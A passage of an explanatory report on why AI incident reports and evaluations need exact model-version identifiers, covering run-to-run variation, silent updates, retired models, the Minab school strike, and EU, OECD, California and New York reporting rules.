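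They first called this "overnight drift", assuming that something had changed at the provider. To check, they repeated the 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two runs on the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of the rankings, and two runs on different days on 80.0%. A second round over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. The answers varied about as much within a day as overnight, so a researcher who compared only Monday's answers with Tuesday's could easily have mistaken ordinary variation for a secret update.

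The probable cause is that shared servers process several customers' requests together to save time. The size of the group can affect the order in which the chips add numbers, and therefore how they round the results. The differences are tiny, but they can change which answer the model gives when two answers score almost equally.

Asking for an exact match makes this variation look larger than it is. Ten solutions form 45 pairs, and a ranking puts every pair in order. If the model swaps two neighbours, 44 pairs are unchanged, but the ranking as a whole no longer matches. In the first repeat of the 100 requests, only 64 of the 4,500 pairs changed order. The same data therefore give three very different impressions:

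| What has to stay the same | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The order of all ten solutions | 78.0% |
| The solution ranked first | 95.0% |
| The order of two solutions, averaged over all pairs | 98.6% |

About 52% of complete rankings would have matched if the pairs had changed independently. The actual figure was higher because the changes were concentrated in 22 rankings, half of which differed by a single swap.

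Zhu and Zhang also accept that their task made the problem worse. In an earlier round with four solutions per problem, all four were right or all four were wrong in about 84% of cases, so the model often had no good reason to prefer one. Results should be more stable on a test with clear right and wrong answers, and average scores should be more stable too. Yu and colleagues' overall scores, for example, hardly changed between runs.

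Researchers who need a full ranking can request it several times and combine the answers. In a simulation based on the measured variation, two combined rankings matched 94% of the time with three requests each, 98% with five, and 99.9% with nine. Using nine requests would make the test up to nine times as expensive.

Some models are also much less consistent than others. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, then measured how much the lists overlapped. The average overlap was 96% for the most consistent model and 39% for the least consistent, gpt-oss-120b. On the same 18 prompts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b had an overlap of 77%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that one model's run-to-run variation applies to another, even within a family.

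### Other providers and private servers

Zhu and Zhang repeated their ranking test with four providers, each running its own model. None came close to 99% agreement:

| Provider | Model | Typical same-day agreement | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | deepseek-v4-flash | 87.9% | One value throughout |
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| Alibaba | qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26 | 77.5% | None |
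| Mistral | mistral-small-2603 | 74.0% | None |

A dated model name in every response isn't enough to make an answer repeatable. OpenAI's API returned "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" every time, yet about 15% of the rankings changed between two runs. Because the models differ, the companies' figures don't show which one runs its servers best.

The system fingerprint didn't help explain the differences either. Two of the four providers didn't supply one. OpenAI's fingerprint changed constantly, and responses with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (85.4%) than responses with different ones (88.4%). DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed and included details such as the precision of the weights, but about 12% of its rankings still differed. The variation seems to come from how the servers group requests from moment to moment, which the fingerprint doesn't record.

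Researchers can avoid sharing a server by running a model themselves. Zhu and Zhang tried this with downloadable weights and software designed to give the same result however many requests it processes together. When the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of the rankings matched. With eight other streams of requests running, 89.3% matched, about as low as on the commercial services. These figures exclude malformed answers, and counting those as disagreements lowers them to 92.8% and 83.0%.

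Zhu and Zhang expected exact agreement on the idle server but didn't get it. They tested only one model on one type of graphics card, so results might agree more closely on other setups. Their experiment shows that a busy server can cause this much variation, but it doesn't show that this was the cause at the four companies.

### Real changes behind an unchanged name

Ordinary variation makes it harder to recognise a real change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an extreme case with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated snapshot that should have stayed the same. The experiment used the snapshot to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. Its main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same procedure in June.

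The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. Eight runs per batch are enough to rule out chance, since the two sets of results don't overlap, but they can't show what changed. OpenAI promises not to change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs, and a new filter, altered serving software or a fault in the experiment's own code could also turn every result into zero. Zhu and Zhang's "overnight drift" is a good reason to be careful about blaming an update. Sending a few questions with known answers in both months would have helped separate these possibilities.

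Vasilyev looked for such changes in consumer chatbots, where users have even less information. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked chatbots from three companies twice a day to score 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. The table gives the average difference between two scores for the same action.

| Comparison | Claude and Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same day | 0.27–0.39 | 0.55 |
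| Runs 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 | About 1.0 |

Scores from different companies' chatbots on the same day usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88. For Claude and Gemini, waiting almost a month therefore changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot. Much of the increase over time probably came from Vasilyev listing the test's actions in a new order each day. Mistral's scores changed much more because the company altered its chat service in the middle of the month.

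He found two other changes that lasted several days. Claude Sonnet 5 normally gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days in September it gave August 2026, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The interface showed little or no sign of any of the three changes.

Vasilyev couldn't tell whether the companies had changed the weights or another part of the system. A reliable registry identifier in the interface would have helped him tell. The exact date would still have been essential, because a paper that gave only "Claude Sonnet 5, September 2026" would have mixed the two sets of answers.

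### Levels of certainty about a version

The levels of identification that Zhu and Zhang want authors to report, labelled L0 to L2, support different claims:

| Level | What the author can identify | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the name of a model on a shared service | A claim about how the service behaved during the test |
| L1 | A snapshot that the provider promises to keep fixed | A claim about particular weights, though answers may still vary |
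| L2 | A hash of weights on the author's own server, with fixed software and a fixed type of hardware | A claim that others can repeat closely, if the author has measured how closely |

An identifier such as MV-2041 would raise many evaluations from L0 to L1. That is enough to compare average scores, since the differences between versions in Yu and Sunkavalli's experiments were much larger than the variation in repeated averages. Reproducing a particular answer would require more than L1.

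The third level needs the most care. Zhu and Zhang originally wrote that a server set up this way would repeat its answers exactly by design, then corrected the claim after testing one. They now advise researchers to test their own server under realistic load before relying on it. An incident investigator could do the same by running the original request many times. If MV-2041 gave the dangerous answer in 3 of 100 attempts, a single safe answer would be weak evidence that it had not given the dangerous one during the incident.

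### Models that nobody can query

An investigator can repeat a request only while the model is available. Sarkar tested models on a commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026, then checked on 17 August whether the service still offered them. The service had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight in the main results, and its error messages gave the date of each withdrawal.

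Sarkar had recorded the models' names, and even a perfect identifier wouldn't have made the service respond. But the models were open, so their weights may still be available elsewhere, and a hash in a registry entry would help readers find the right files. Readers still couldn't be sure of repeating the original test, because Sarkar had no way to check which weights the service had used.

Researchers usually cannot find another copy of a closed model. Evertz and colleagues published their hate-speech results in December 2025. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0125-preview, one of the models they tested, on 26 March 2026, according to a user's reply to the company's *Deprecation notice*. The paper gives the snapshot's exact name, but readers can no longer use OpenAI's API to check whether it finds only 41% of the hateful posts, as the paper reports.

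Access can also end in the middle of a study. Sonnet 4 marked all of Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays. Before it was due to mark the English ones, it was reclassified as a "legacy" model, which made it unavailable to accounts like Sunkavalli's. In the next check, which sent a fixed set of 12 essays to every model, all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed. Angermeir and colleagues encountered retired models in at least four of the 18 studies they tried to repeat. Model retirement was the only obstacle they found that was specific to commercial language models.

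OpenAI labels a model "deprecated" once it has announced a retirement date, and customers can use the model until that date. A registry could show the same label and date in each entry, so that anyone relying on an old result could repeat the test before the model is retired.

After the shutdown, the saved answers are the best remaining evidence. Sarkar had kept 293 complete outputs and could still use them to check the models' accuracy and correct mistakes in the analysis after half of the main models were no longer available. Readers can also rescore the more than 110,000 responses that Sunkavalli collected or check them for errors, but they can't ask a withdrawn model new questions.

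## Who can supply the version after an incident, and what the law asks for

After a developer retires a model, a log may be the only way to identify the version involved in an incident. The person harmed rarely has that log, and the companies that have it may each hold only part of the information needed. Most official incident report forms don't clearly require the model version.

### From the user to the developer

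Suppose that in October, a second hospital gets a dangerous answer from Ward Assistant. The software company behind Ward Assistant now rents Finch from a cloud company instead of using Alder's own API, so four organisations are involved:

| Organisation | What it can see | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The question, the answer, the time and the name "Ward Assistant" | That the product uses Finch |
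| The software company | The full prompt, the settings and the name it requested, "finch" | Which weights the cloud company ran |
| The cloud company | Which weights were on the server that answered | What the product is for, or that it harmed anyone |
| Alder | Which versions it supplied to the cloud company, and when | That the request ever took place |

The cloud company still offers the original weights, MV-2041, and also has its own 4-bit copy, MV-2110. If it serves both under the name "finch", the software company's log won't show which one produced a response. The cloud company could check its server records, but if it deletes them after 30 days and the hospital complains after 40, it may no longer be able to identify the version.

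Asking Alder could mislead an investigator. Alder withdrew MV-2041 in September and now offers only MV-2058, so its staff might reasonably say that "Finch" meant MV-2058 in October. The cloud company could prevent this mistake by sending the identifier with every answer, ideally in a signed receipt, if the software company saved it and made it available to the hospital.

The chain is shorter when one company builds the model and runs the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. That company can usually identify the version involved if it has kept its logs, so the difficulty is getting it to disclose what it knows.

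Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that, for incidents in general, no single organisation can see every sign of harm. They examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found explicit measures for "downstream attribution" in only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's measure is a watermark in its models' output, which could help show where a piece of text came from but wouldn't necessarily identify the model version. The other nine companies may do more than their public documents describe.

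Automatic monitoring won't remove the need for user reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people may well have the least technical information.

They recommend that companies log the model version together with inputs, outputs and settings, but warn that conversation logs threaten users' privacy. A company could reduce this conflict by deleting the conversation early and keeping only the time, the response ID and the version. Those details reveal little about the user, and they would be enough to identify the version if the hospital had saved its own copy of the answer.

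### The Minab school strike

A missile strike in Iran shows how little a developer may know about the use of its model. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 120 children. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), US Central Command was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to suggest and rank targets and match weapons to them.

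In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. He told Bloomberg that Anthropic didn't have access to that information. He also said he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

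Because Maven includes several AI tools, investigators would first have to establish whether Claude was involved with this target. Palantir or the military would probably have the logs that could show this, and those logs might also show which version of Claude was used. Anthropic might be able to list the versions it had supplied, but that wouldn't show which one, if any, Central Command had used that day.

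The military hasn't supplied the missing information. In March, George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using Claude. Amnesty International USA later reported that a Senate committee had voted to limit the defence secretary's travel funds until he released the investigation into the strike.

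The OECD's incident monitor has two entries that give different accounts of the same strike. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), from March, attributes a fatal targeting error to a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", and gives a death toll of 165 to 180. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), from June, says only that Claude was reportedly involved and mentions around 120 dead children. Software wrote both summaries, and neither names a version. An editor who added a version from the public evidence would be guessing, and a researcher counting incidents that involved Claude might count the strike twice.

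### The European Commission's two forms

The European Commission has published two incident forms, for different kinds of AI and different recipients. The first is a draft for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in recruitment or credit scoring. The company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, would send the form to a national authority.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has fields for the system's EU database number, name, model, catalogue number, serial number, batch number, software version and firmware version. These fields would suit a physical product such as a washing machine, and "model" probably means a product model because it appears beside the catalogue number.

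The form has no separate field for an AI model from another company. If Ward Assistant's maker had to complete the form, it could correctly enter "3.2" as the software version and never mention Finch. It could add Finch to the general description, but nothing on the form prompts it to.

The European Commission could still add fields for the underlying model and its version to the incident report form before the duty to report begins. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, confirms that the delay covers incident reports and still describes the form as a draft. The duty will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

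Once the duty applies, it should help preserve evidence. Freshfields' *Commission launches consultation on serious AI incident reporting rules* (2025) explains that providers must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect later analysis. If Ward Assistant's maker switched to another model on the day of the incident without keeping a record, investigators might be unable to reproduce the dangerous answer.

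The Commission's other form is for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable ones. These developers report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) says that the Commission published the form on 4 November 2025 and that its fields follow the EU's code of practice for these models.

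*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the nine required items. One is "the model involved in the serious incident", but the list doesn't mention a version. A developer could plausibly enter either "Finch" or "MV-2041".

Another item is an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. This analysis would be hard to do properly without establishing the model version. But it isn't due with the initial report, and developers have up to 60 days after resolving the incident to submit a final report. They must keep their documentation for at least five years, which would help an investigator who asked for the version later.

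Sidhu and colleagues appear to cite the wrong form. They describe the serial numbers and firmware versions on the high-risk form but cite the general-purpose one.

One dangerous answer could lead to two reports, one from Ward Assistant's maker naming its product to a national authority and one from Alder naming Finch to the AI Office. The high-risk form has a space for listing other authorities that have already received a report. Officials could learn of the second report from that list, but they couldn't tell whether both companies meant the same version of Finch. If both forms required the registry identifier, officials could match the reports and notice if the companies disagreed.

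### International and independent proposals

The OECD has tried to give governments a common set of questions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory. The eighth criterion, the "name and version" of the AI system or product, is an optional text box.

The mandatory criteria are a title, a description, the AI's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The version and the date are optional, so a valid report could omit both, even though the date might help someone identify the version.

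The version is optional because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report an incident, including a patient who can describe the harm but doesn't know the version. Developers could answer more questions than patients. Perset and colleagues allow governments to make more criteria mandatory, so a government could require the version from developers and leave it optional for everyone else.

In its draft guidance for the high-risk form, the European Commission (2025) aims to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible. But the OECD's form has one box for the name and version, while the Commission's form splits the details that identify a product across several boxes.

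The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has proposed components for a mandatory reporting scheme. According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET would require more detailed technical documentation than the Commission, including model cards and system cards, developers' published descriptions of their models. Those documents identify the version only if the developer wrote them clearly. For example, attaching OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 to an incident report would leave the version uncertain.

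Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with required fields for "model name" and "model version". Reporters can repeat these fields for every system that may have contributed, so the hospital's report could list Finch and a separate safety filter. Reporters can also describe the tools connected to the model and how much it could do on its own.

The template could still produce false precision. Sidhu and colleagues want reporters to mark information as known, estimated or unknown, and they provide boxes for this beside dates and numbers of people, but not beside the version. A nurse who had to fill in that field might write "latest" or copy a name from the company's website. With the same three boxes, the nurse could choose "unknown" and the software company could correct the entry in a follow-up report, which the template allows.

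| Form | Status | What identifies the model |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, high-risk systems | Draft | No separate field, though the product's software version has one |
| European Commission, general-purpose models | Published | "The model involved", according to act legal |
| OECD | Framework for governments to adopt | Name and version of the system or product, optional |
| CSET | Proposal | Technical documents such as model cards |
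| Sidhu and colleagues | Proposal | Model name and version, both required |

### California and New York

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

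According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's reporting system must include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

None of these is a model name or version. A developer could give the version in the description, and Cal OES might be able to request it, because the law doesn't rule out further questions. The office's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for developers and the public but doesn't list the form's questions.

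Most incidents in public databases would fall outside this law. It covers the theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If Finch gave one patient bad advice, Alder probably wouldn't have to report it.

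Alder's 15-day deadline runs from when it discovers an incident, so the 15 days might never begin if the hospital complained only to the software company. The law doesn't require the software company or the cloud company to notify Alder.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes an earlier, considerably different version of the law, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That bill would have banned models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have required incident reports to include the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a short description, but not the model version.

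New York later replaced its definition of an incident with California's, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A developer may therefore have to report the same event to both states, and officials could compare the reports if both forms had the same field for the model version. New York may or may not obtain the version, depending on the form its new AI office uses.

The shorter deadline makes an incomplete first report more likely, because three days may not be enough to trace an answer through two other companies. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so a regulator could accept "Finch, version not yet known" at first and require the identifier later.

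### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of an incident report private. A full report might contain a customer's conversations. It might also contain the developer's system prompt and details of its safeguards, which competitors could learn from. A report about a model in internal use could reveal an unannounced product.

Security is a stronger reason. Suppose the cloud company was still offering MV-2041 when a report explained how to make it reveal patients' records. Publishing the identifier with the method would tell attackers which systems to look for and what to try. The California legislature gives a similar reason for keeping reports confidential, which is that their contents could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

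Developers also fear lawsuits. With a public identifier, a lawyer could find all the reported incidents involving the same version and use them to argue that the developer knew about a fault. Some developers might respond by reporting fewer incidents or describing them more vaguely.

Act legal notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but says it's not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The draft high-risk form states that submitting it isn't a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. A victim might still be able to use the report in court despite these assurances.

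California protects developers more strongly by exempting incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but only with anonymised and combined information that doesn't reveal trade secrets or threaten security. If the office listed a version such as "MV-2041", anyone could look up the developer, so the report would no longer be anonymous. The public is therefore unlikely to learn versions from the report, even if developers give them to the state.

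These arguments justify withholding prompts, logs and unfixed flaws much better than they justify withholding the identifier of a released model. Customers already use names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" in their software. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also has a field for the "unique identifier(s)" of the models or versions it covers. A developer can therefore hardly call the same identifier a trade secret in an incident report.

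The link between the identifier and a harm is the sensitive part, because it could damage the developer's reputation, possibly unfairly if a customer's system prompt was to blame. But customers need it to decide whether to keep using the version. Withholding it permanently would protect the developer but harm customers, though a delay until the developer has fixed a security flaw would protect both.

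### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The reports include the version of the driving system, but NHTSA lets companies keep it private.

The order let companies claim the version as confidential business information, along with the written account of the crash and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its system was designed for. NHTSA receives this information but removes it from the public data, where a label marks each omission. Researchers can count these labels to see how often a company withholds the version.

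Tesla has routinely withheld the software version from public crash records. People can therefore count the crashes Tesla reports but can't use these records to compare software releases. Tesla's cars show owners their software version, so the version itself is hardly a secret. As with language models, the company is protecting the connection between a version and a crash.

The order still gives NHTSA much more than California's four items would. The agency's investigators can look for a release with an unusual number of crashes and ask the company about it. But an owner deciding whether to trust the latest update has to rely on NHTSA to notice a problem and announce it.

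### A public identifier with restricted details

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the identifier and a few basic facts, and give the rest to a regulator. The hospital's October incident might be divided like this:

| Public | Available only to the regulator |
|---|---|
| MV-2041, marked "known" | Server logs that show which weights answered |
| October 2026 | The exact time and response ID |
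| Harm to one person's health | Medical records and the conversation |
| Ward Assistant 3.2 | The full system prompt |
| Cause not yet established | Early findings and any unfixed security flaw |

The EU already has parts of this arrangement. Developers publish version identifiers in their training summaries, while the information they give officials through the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is confidential. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the same protection to information developers send to the AI Office. The Commission could keep incident reports confidential and publish only the left-hand column.

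Exceptions could follow California's rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer that removes something from one of these documents must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for incidents would let a developer withhold an identifier while it fixed a flaw, but readers would know that the identifier existed. A deadline would stop the developer from withholding it indefinitely.

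The public would still have to trust the cloud company to have identified the right version. Someone who looked up MV-2041 could find the university's test scores, but couldn't check the server logs to confirm that MV-2041 had given the dangerous answer. If the cloud company had confused MV-2041 with the 4-bit copy, only the regulator would have a chance of noticing.

The public also couldn't judge whether the model or the system prompt was responsible. The software company might blame Finch, while Alder might blame the prompt. The evidence that could settle the dispute would be in the restricted column. The regulator could let an independent investigator examine that evidence and publish a conclusion without the private details.

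Unreported incidents would be even harder to detect. If MV-2041 had only one public incident, its customers might have reported fewer of their problems. A regulator could inspect companies' complaint records to find out, but the public couldn't.
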